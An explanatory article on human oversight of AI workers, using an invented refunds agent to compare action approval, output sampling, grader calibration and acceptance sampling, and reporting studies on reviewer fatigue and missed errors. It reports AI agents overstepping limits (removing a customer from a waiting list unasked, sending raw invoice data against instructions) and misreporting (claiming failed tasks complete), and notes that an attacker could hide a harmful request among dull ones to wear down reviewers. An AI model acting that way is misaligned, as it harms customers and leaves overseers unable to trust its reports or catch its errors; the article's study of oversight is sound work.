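# Human oversight of AI workers beyond approval: sampling, performance review, exceptions, access reviews and retirement

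## AI workers, action approval and the oversight around it

Human oversight of AI workers means people in an organisation monitoring AI agents that hold standing jobs, and correcting, restricting or stopping them when their work goes wrong. Its best-known form is action approval, where a person must agree to a step before the agent takes it. An agent that decides refunds or repairs software can handle thousands of cases a week, many more than a small team can approve one by one. Organisations therefore also read samples of finished work, track performance figures, decide unusual cases themselves, repair errors, check which systems the agent can still reach, change its job and eventually end it.

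### Agents and AI workers

An AI agent is software in which a language model works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: plan how to make progress on the task, act with the available tools, and observe the outcome. The model plans, and the software around it, called the harness, converts the model's text into real operations, such as a database query or a payment, and returns the results to the model. "Plan" here means to produce output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and implies nothing about human-like understanding.

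The same model can be harmless in one setting and risky in another, so Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system: the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They then ask how much the system may change without further permission, how long its goals and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the live world. An AI worker, meaning an agent with a standing job in an organisation and its own tools, permissions and stream of cases, ranks fairly high on all three measures. A coding assistant that a developer opens for an afternoon is an agent but not an AI worker, though it would become one if it were given its own account and assigned every incoming bug report.

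Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most customer-facing agents had narrow, high-volume jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering queries from a handbook. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Refunds are a borderline case because each sum is small, but the agent needs access to customer records and to money.

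### The refunds agent

In this invented example, a retailer runs an agent that decides 10,000 refund requests a week. The agent can read customer and order records and send money through the payment system. It may refund up to $200 without approval, and about 300 requests a week exceed that limit. The returns manager is the agent's owner, the named person who answers for its work, its access and whether it stays in use. Four reviewers report to her and judge the agent's proposed or finished work. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have such an identifiable, answerable party, and they observe that deterrents that work on employees, such as dismissal, do not apply to software.

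A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and attaches a photograph. The harness passes the model the message, the refund rules and a list of tools. The model requests the order record, which shows delivery eleven days ago and no earlier refund. It compares these facts with the rule on damaged goods and proposes refunding $64 to the original card. An automated check (a rule or model that passes, blocks or flags an agent's actions or outputs) then compares the amount with the price paid and the $200 limit. The refund passes, so the harness sends the payment instruction and returns the confirmation to the model. The model drafts a reply to the customer and closes the case without a person having looked at it.

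If the item had been a $340 coffee machine, the harness would have held the payment instruction and placed it in a reviewer's queue with the order record and the photograph. The harness releases the payment if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise, it returns the rejection to the model as an observation and the loop continues, perhaps with a request for more evidence.

Suppose instead that the kettle was a gift, and the person who received it wants the money on a different card. The agent's standing rules do not cover this, so the case is an exception, meaning one that the rules do not settle or that the retailer reserves for a person. The agent should escalate it, which means handing it to someone with authority to decide it. That person has to work out the answer, whereas the approver of the coffee machine refund only accepts or rejects an answer that the agent has already proposed.

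### What counts as action approval

Action approval means that a person must say yes to a single proposed action before the agent carries it out. This checkpoint comes between planning and acting in the agent's loop, and is normally part of the harness. A harness checkpoint blocks an unapproved payment whatever text the model produces, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. If the requirement to ask before paying is only an instruction in the prompt, it works only if the model follows it.

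The definition of action approval is narrow and excludes several familiar arrangements. If payments wait thirty minutes so that a reviewer can cancel them, a payment goes through without anyone's approval when the reviewer does nothing. If a manager signs once for an overnight batch of 2,000 refunds, the signature is required, but the manager hasn't approved each refund individually. Automated checks are also excluded because no person is involved.

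Human approval is worthwhile where an action is hard to undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. A weakness of this advice is that somebody has to foresee which actions need a checkpoint, and in a case like the gym's, a designer thinking about bookings could easily forget the waiting list.

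Volume is the other difficulty. If a careful check takes three minutes, approving all 10,000 refunds would take 500 hours a week, but four reviewers with 30 hours each have 120. Approving only the 300 refunds above the limit would take 15 hours and leave 105 for everything else. Telling the reviewers to go faster could turn their checks into rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that degrades in this way under heavy throughput.

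### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

People who work on AI use "human in the loop" to mean several things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses become training data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override its output. They compare the in-the-loop human to a gate and the on-the-loop human to a switch.

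By this test, the reviewer of the $340 refund is in the loop, and a reviewer who can cancel a payment during a thirty-minute delay is on the loop. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between the two arrangements, although an older scale of automation levels places them side by side, as if the delay only gave the machine slightly more freedom. The refunds agent supports their argument, because when the reviewer goes to lunch, payments that need approval stop while delayed payments go through.

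Batch review is harder to classify. Baum and Laux treat decisions released only after batch review as delayed on-the-loop supervision, but they also hold that any mandatory sign-off is a gate. The second rule seems the better guide, so the classification depends on whether the batch would be released without a sign-off.

Baum and Laux class after-the-fact review as asynchronous on-the-loop control. They say that it corrects the system's future behaviour, since the decision has already happened. That is a little too pessimistic for refunds, because the retailer can still pay on Friday a customer whom the agent wrongly refused on Monday, though it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a position "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. Setting the $200 limit fits this position, and Baum and Laux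 would call it anticipatory control because it restricts what the agent may do before any case arrives.

Supervising every refund live is barely practical. At 10,000 cases a week, the agent finishes about one a minute, day and night, and a careful check takes three minutes. Software developers can supervise agents more easily because they are using the agents themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers and describes four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The list may not be complete, since 12 of the 17 worked for the same company, but it does show that oversight can begin well before the agent acts. With the refunds agent, the customer starts the case, and the people responsible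 for the agent are not there to watch it work.

### The forms of oversight compared

Most of the oversight around approval happens after the agent acts or between cases. Output sampling reviews a chosen part of the finished work to estimate the quality of all of it. Performance review tracks key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers the organisation regularly uses to judge the agent. Error correction repairs a wrong decision, sometimes by rollback, which returns a system to its state before the action. An access review checks whether the agent still needs each permission it holds. A role review examines the job's case types, permitted actions and limits. It may lead to requalification, a fresh test of the agent after a change that makes its earlier record unreliable. Retirement is the planned end of the role.

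| Form | What it examines | When it acts | What it can prevent | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action approval | One proposed action | Before the action | A wrong payment above the limit | Actions that need no approval; patterns across cases |
| Output sampling | A selection of finished cases | Days after the decision | Repetition of a common error | Most rare errors |
| Performance review | Trends in KPIs | Weekly or monthly | A long, unnoticed decline | Which customers suffered; anything no KPI measures |
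| Exception decisions | An unusual case | While the case is open | A rule applied where it does not fit | Unusual cases that the agent handles as ordinary ones |
| Error correction | A case known to be wrong | After discovery | Lasting harm from that case | Errors that nobody has found |
| Access review | Each permission | On a schedule or after a trigger | Misuse of access the agent no longer needs | Bad decisions within permitted access |
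| Role review | The job and its limits | When the model, the rules or the record changes | Work beyond what the agent's tests support | Single errors |
| Retirement | The ending of the role | At the end of the agent's use | Leftover access and abandoned cases | Past errors missing from the records |

Some of these forms of oversight can catch a fault that others miss. Suppose the agent counts the 30-day return period from purchase instead of delivery, and so wrongly refuses 150 customers a week. Action approval catches none of these refusals, because a refusal involves no payment to approve. The agent doesn't escalate them, because it detects nothing unusual in each case. The refusal rate rises from 9 to 10.5 per cent, which a manager might put down to the season. A random sample of 200 finished cases would contain about three of the wrong refusals, enough for an attentive reviewer to ask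 what they have in common.

### Oversight and observation

Finding three wrong refusals helps only if someone acts on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. Observation is monitoring without the power to intervene. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and bring it to a safe halt. An ordinary refunds agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the requirement is still a good description of what oversight involves.

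*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work. The person must have the means to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise the risk (epistemic access), be able to control their own conduct, which fatigue can prevent (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

A retailer's reviewer might read 200 finished refunds a week and write up the mistakes, but be unable to pause the agent, reverse a decision or change a rule. On her own she is an observer, because she has knowledge without causal power. Whether the retailer has oversight depends on what happens to her notes. Gaube and colleagues allow for oversight shared by several people, so she and the owner oversee the agent together if the owner must read her notes and can lower the limit or stop the agent. If the notes are only filed,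 nobody oversees it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in practice, where tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. The study counts this as after-the-fact oversight, which seems right if somebody acts on the feedback.

Suppose a manager can switch the agent off at any moment but sees only a dashboard of refusal rates, handling times and complaints. She has causal power but very little knowledge. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and her off switch is a fair example. She can still monitor the agent, since Gaube and colleagues' definition of monitoring allows aggregate figures, and if refunds doubled overnight she would see it and could act. But she does not oversee individual cases, because nothing on her screen separates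 150 wrong refusals from 150 right ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that review of aggregate performance copes well with volume but detects harm to individuals late. Access to the underlying case records, and time to read some of them, would help her more than another chart.

When the reviewer and the manager work in the same company, there is a further risk that the reviewer assumes the manager will act, while the manager assumes the reviewer would have reported any problem. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where two formally designated overseers might each have left responsibility to the other. The usual remedy is to name an owner, but this does little good unless that person has both the reviewer's findings and the manager's power to switch the AI worker off.

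Sources also disagree about whether a person who approves actions is an overseer. Baum and Laux say that approval alone does not make someone an overseer, because a person whose click the process needs is part of that process, and someone who clicks "approve" without judgment is not overseeing anything. Most guidance, including IMDA's, treats approval as central to oversight. The two views are closer than they seem, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve actions and oversee. Their argument is strongest as a warning about independence. A reviewer with a queue to clear has a reason to get through it quickly, so someone else should check the approvals. IMDA recommends regular audits of the human oversight itself.

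### The stages of an agent's working life

An AI worker passes through design, trial, operation, change and retirement. In design, the owner sets the role, the refund limit and the permissions. In the trial, people check most or all of the agent's decisions. They check fewer in operation, as organisations tend to loosen approval as the agent builds a good record. Change covers a new model, a new rule or a wider role, and any of these can send the agent back to trial. The retailer does not fully control when changes happen, because the model's supplier can update the model while the agent is at work. Retirement ends the agent's access and running processes and closes its open cases.

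## How much reviewers catch

Human oversight works only if reviewers notice errors. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer or automated check catches. If the refunds agent proposes ten wrong payments above the $200 limit and a reviewer stops four of them, her detection rate is 40 per cent. This rate can't be calculated from the approval log, because a wrong refund that she approved looks the same there as a right one.

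The first argument against relying on approval alone is that agents produce actions faster than people can read them. People also pay less attention to each prompt when they answer the same kind all day. Because errors are rare, an action approved without reading is nearly always fine, so approval becomes a habit and the occasional harmful action gets through.

### Agents act faster than people can read

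*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

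Reviewers need time to read a request properly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested several approval screens on 80 volunteers. When they saw only a short description of the proposed action, they took a median of 16 seconds to decide and approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. When they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they took a median of 39 seconds and approved 32.5 per cent.

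The best objection is that most actions don't need a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single operations such as running code or sending a message) and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. The retailer already follows this logic by requiring approval for only 300 of 10,000 refunds.

There is a good case against having a person approve every action, but someone still has to pick the right actions to review. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the tool is permitted, so the request looks harmless on its own. Automatic selection is also difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a filter on 125 agent actions, most of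 them chosen to be difficult. The filter caught every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one to a person as well.

### What 1,053 testers caught

The largest measurement of approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each command instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment comparing the two.

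A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

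The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, so adding human review to the classifier would have gained about half a percentage point. If their mistakes were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, not 6. Presumably the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to judge.

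The testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk may read more closely. A refunds reviewer also differs from the testers, because judging requests is her job rather than an interruption to it. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. A buyer would also want to know how often the classifier blocks safe commands.

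Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison is persuaded that auto mode is better than constant approval, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still get through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

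Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work could explain part of the gap.

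### Attention falls with repetition

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent is the clearest sign that repetition dulls attention, although testers who had answered fifty prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change in the field, following 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

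Reviewers may instead have approved more because the agents improved over those seven months, in which case their trust was justified. Yu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, since they had no direct measure of code quality, but they think the fall in comments favours habit. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, which weakens that inference. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, which is somewhat stronger evidence because it shows that reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

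The tester experiment avoids the problem of justified trust. A good record makes an agent less likely to take a harmful action, but the planted command was dangerous regardless of how well the agent had behaved before.

### Errors are rare

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they click reflexively, but even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous. We can infer very little about how much reviewers catch from an approval rate unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal.

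People do, however, miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

The approval studies are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people using the simplest screen refused 45 per cent of those. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The studies also used different tasks and people, and neither varied how often danger appeared.

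Rare errors in refunds often do little harm in total. If 3 of the 300 large refunds each week are wrong, a reviewer who misses all of them costs the retailer perhaps a thousand dollars. But an engineer who wrongly approves the deletion of a customer database can do more damage with one click than the refunds reviewer does in a year.

### Convincing work hides its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a technology company use an agent that browses the web. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping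 basket, when the basket held two. Nobody did these tasks without the agent, so the study can't separate the effect of automation bias from the difficulty of the tasks. However, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

In a later test with twelve people, a redesigned screen helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When users of the new screen missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than users of the old screen.

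Visible failures are much easier to catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that failed the checks, and sometimes code with a defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a habit that would produce the same mistake.

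A reviewer also cannot rely on the agent to report its own failures. *CURA* (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer and found that it claimed the task was complete at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs. A refunds reviewer needs the order record as well as the agent's closing note, because "refused, outside the return period" would look correct for all 150 refusals in which the agent counted from the wrong date.

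### How oversight can wear down the overseer

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its human operator practises the task, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and they must take over. In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi applied the idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires.

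One argument for why agents need supervision while they work is that tests before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and reviewing outputs alone misses errors. But live supervision is very demanding. The overseer must follow a long plan, a stream of tool calls and the agent's explanations, usually while doing another job. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating fluent prose or a citation as a sign of accuracy.

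The shortcuts do more damage over time, because the agent now does the work that kept the person's knowledge fresh. Experts get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn the task. The effect could then reinforce itself. If a developer trains or evaluates agents on user approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them.

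Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but a worn-down reviewer may not use them well, and explanations can raise trust without justification, which is roughly what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. Finally, they say that expecting better-aligned models to make oversight unnecessary assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

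The argument is plausible, but some parts have better evidence than others. Experiments show directly that people miss errors in finished work and that attention fades within a session. The evidence on lasting skill loss comes mostly from older forms of automation and from people using AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, and none of it comes from studies that followed reviewers of agents over months or years. The difference between fading attention and lost skill matters because a break may restore attention but will not teach a reviewer to recognise a forged receipt if she hasn't handled a refund herself for two years.

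### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study supports a more optimistic view. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

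The change in interruptions is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the product's default settings push newcomers towards approval. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions suggest that users were paying attention, but they don't show how many harmful actions anyone caught.

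As with the manager's off switch, the power to intervene is not enough by itself. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people must also be able to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A developer watching one agent edit one program may be able to do this, but the retailer has to create the opportunity with samples, alerts and delayed payments, or agents that stop to ask.

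Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both positions reject routine approval of every step and want people to see what the agent is doing. They disagree mainly about whether experience makes a person a better overseer. Rising interruptions suggest that it can, while the figures from long sessions suggest that repetition makes oversight worse. Both may be right, since choosing when to look differs from answering a queue of prompts.

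### Where approval still works

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger, but they show that people engage with the decision. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes an outcome the user cares about. The refunds manager could use approval in the same way, to decide on a proposed change to the damaged-goods rule that might affect hundreds of later cases.

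Approval is also still well suited to actions that are hard to undo. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

How many unsafe actions reviewers catch depends heavily on what the screen shows them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, unsafe approvals fell from 55 to 43 per cent when the screen added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5 per cent when it also added the user's original restriction and the log of earlier steps. A fourth screen combined the relevant facts from the log into a single statement of what the action would do. Unsafe approvals fell to 24 per cent with that screen, although the difference from the third was small enough to be chance. Reviewers also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86 per cent with the fourth screen compared with 92 per cent with the simplest.

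For the $340 coffee machine, a good screen would show the photograph, the rule and the customer's earlier refunds, with a plain note that approval would give the customer a fourth damaged-goods refund in six weeks. A button marked "Approve $340?" encourages the reviewer to check only that the amount looks normal.

### Measuring and protecting attention

An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate with seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among real cases. Suppose the retailer plants 40 wrong refunds among the 1,200 that reviewers approve or reject in four weeks, and the harness blocks payment on the planted ones. If the reviewers catch 26, their detection rate is 65 per cent, though with only 40 cases the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 50 and 80 per cent. The retailer can also use the rate to correct its estimate of the agent's errors, to account for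 those that reviewers missed.

Seeding works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. A $9,000 refund for a kettle is so obvious that it tests little beyond whether the reviewer is paying attention. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers notice them because of the low-prevalence effect, but the measured catch rate may not hold after seeding stops. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who recommend the method, warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers may turn it into a performance score. A retailer that wants reliable results should respond to missed seeds with a break, a rotation or more training.

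Without a measure like this, the retailer can only guess how well its safeguard works. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report an interdisciplinary seminar's view that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly evaluating and revising it. They list the detection of wrong outputs among the things to measure.

Limits on reviewer load address fatigue directly. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 per cent. In symbols, reliability after *n* reviews is

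r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With *C* set at 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions is 60 per cent by the 45th review and 20 per cent from the 65th. When this reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When the filter sent the reviewer only 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, including some that the filter approved by itself. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it isn't evidence about real people, but it shows how more review could reduce safety. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful request among many dull ones.

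The four refunds reviewers each handle about 15 approvals a working day. If the manager lowered the limit so that 2,000 refunds a week needed approval, each reviewer would have 100 a day, or five hours of checking at three minutes each. The work would just fit into the team's 120 hours a week, but reviewers might not stay attentive for that long each day. The manager could test this by seeding errors early and late in the day, which would also replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long unbroken runs of approvals.

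Keeping some cases for people to decide protects their skill. The retailer might give its reviewers 100 ordinary refund requests a week to decide without seeing the agent's answer, which would take ten hours at six minutes each. The reviewers stay familiar with receipts, photographs and awkward customers, and their decisions give the retailer an independent standard for checking the agent's. A cheaper option is to have reviewers record their own decision on an approval case before they see the agent's proposal, so that it cannot anchor their judgment. Cases kept for people cost more than the agent's and the customers may wait longer, so managers will be tempted to drop the practice when the queue grows.

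### Calibrating a model as grader

Another response to limited attention is to have a second model read the finished cases and mark each as correct or wrong. This grader needs testing before anyone relies on it, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets out a procedure that transfers easily to refunds.

Experts first write down what counts as a wrong decision, then independently label the same cases. If they often disagree, the definition is unclear, so they revise it and label fresh cases. Once their labels are consistent, they set aside some labelled cases that nobody uses to write the grader's instructions or choose its settings. The grader then judges these cases, and the experts compare its answers with their own labels.

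The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which grader and experts agree, but it misleads when most decisions are correct. Suppose an expert and a grader judge 100 refunds:

| | Expert says correct | Expert says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader says correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader says wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cases. But each of them says "correct" 90 per cent of the time, so two people labelling at random with those frequencies would both say "correct" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and both say "wrong" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the pair achieved:

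κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is only moderate. The table shows that the grader missed five of the ten wrong refunds. A useless grader that marked every refund as correct would also agree with this expert 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa shifts with the proportion of errors in the test set, so Jarmak recommends reporting the error rates separately. In one of her examples, a grader flags 32 of 40 defective items (a detection rate of 80 per cent) and wrongly flags 12 of 80 good ones (a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent). The test set deliberately contains many defects, because a random sample might include only two or three, and missing one would greatly change the detection rate.

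At those rates, if 200 of the retailer's 10,000 refund decisions in a normal week are wrong, the grader flags 160 of them along with 1,470 of the 9,800 correct ones. Reviewers would spend about 81 hours on the flagged cases and find nothing wrong with nine in ten, which again creates the conditions in which people stop paying attention. The retailer could set a stricter threshold for flagging, but it would then miss more errors. Jarmak suggests basing the threshold on how many false alarms reviewers can handle.

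Graders also have biases. Some give higher scores to longer answers or to answers in the style of their own model family, and others match experts on easy cases but pass answers with subtle defects. Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect can expose these biases. The experts should retest the grader whenever its model, the refund rules or the case format changes. People should also keep reading a sample that includes cases the grader passed, because reviewing only flagged cases won't reveal the errors the grader missed.

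## Sampling finished work

At three minutes a case, one reviewer can read 200 of the refunds agent's 10,000 weekly decisions in ten hours. How much the retailer can learn about the other 9,800 depends mainly on how it chose the 200. Engineers and auditors developed most of the sampling methods it needs long before AI agents existed, and those methods apply to refunds with little change.

### Reasons to read finished cases

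The retailer might read finished cases to estimate the agent's error rate, to decide whether to release a batch of payments, or to find the most damaging mistakes. For an estimate, it should pick cases at random so that the sample resembles the whole week's work. To decide on a batch, it should also pick cases at random, and set in advance how many errors it will accept. To find damaging mistakes, reviewers should choose the cases most likely to contain them, such as those that involve large sums, involve customers with many claims, or led to complaints.

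Problems arise when someone treats the results of a targeted review as if they came from a random sample, or the reverse. If a reviewer examines 50 suspicious refunds and finds 10 wrong, she can't conclude that the agent's error rate is 20 per cent, because she chose refunds that looked wrong. A random sample can be used to estimate the error rate, but it misses most individual errors. If 200 of a week's 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 will include about four of them, and probably not the most expensive one.

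*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends using both random and risk-based selection and reporting the results separately. The paper's audits test whether researchers at AI companies understand the work that AI has done for them, but the advice applies equally well to refunds.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Acceptance sampling comes from telephone manufacturing. The Bell System handled parts in large lots, and testing every part often cost more than it was worth. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out how few parts an inspector could test while still protecting the buyer. The inspector tests a random sample and accepts the lot if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, the inspector tests every remaining part. The buyer chooses the share of defects that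 makes a lot unsatisfactory and the acceptable chance of accepting such a lot. Dodge and Romig call this chance the consumer's risk.

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives an example with lots of 1,000 parts, of which 0.45 per cent are normally defective. Every plan in the table used for this example has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a lot in which 3 per cent of the parts are defective.

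| Parts in sample | Defects allowed | Chance of having to test a normal lot in full | Average parts tested per normal lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |

The smallest sample turns out to be the most expensive plan, because a single stray defect sends the inspector through the whole lot.

The retailer could use the plan that needs the least review time by holding the agent's decisions and releasing them in ten lots of 1,000 a week. At the normal error rate, reviewers would check about 2,050 cases, which would take 102.5 of the 105 hours they have left after approvals. But if the error rate rose to 3 per cent, nine lots in ten would fail and the reviewers would need about 459 hours.

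Dodge and Romig saw this extra work as a useful incentive because it raised the manufacturer's costs until the manufacturer fixed the process. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also aims to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer. Neither kind of pressure works on an agent, so the burden would fall on the retailer's reviewers and customers. The owner should plan to pause the agent after two or three failed lots instead of leaving four people to check everything.

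In these plans, the defect count determines what the inspector does next. Dodge and Romig state that they do not use it to "estimate" the quality of the lot. A lot passes with two errors in a sample of 170, although 3 per cent of its decisions could be wrong. A manager who reports "all ten lots passed" has therefore not estimated their error rates.

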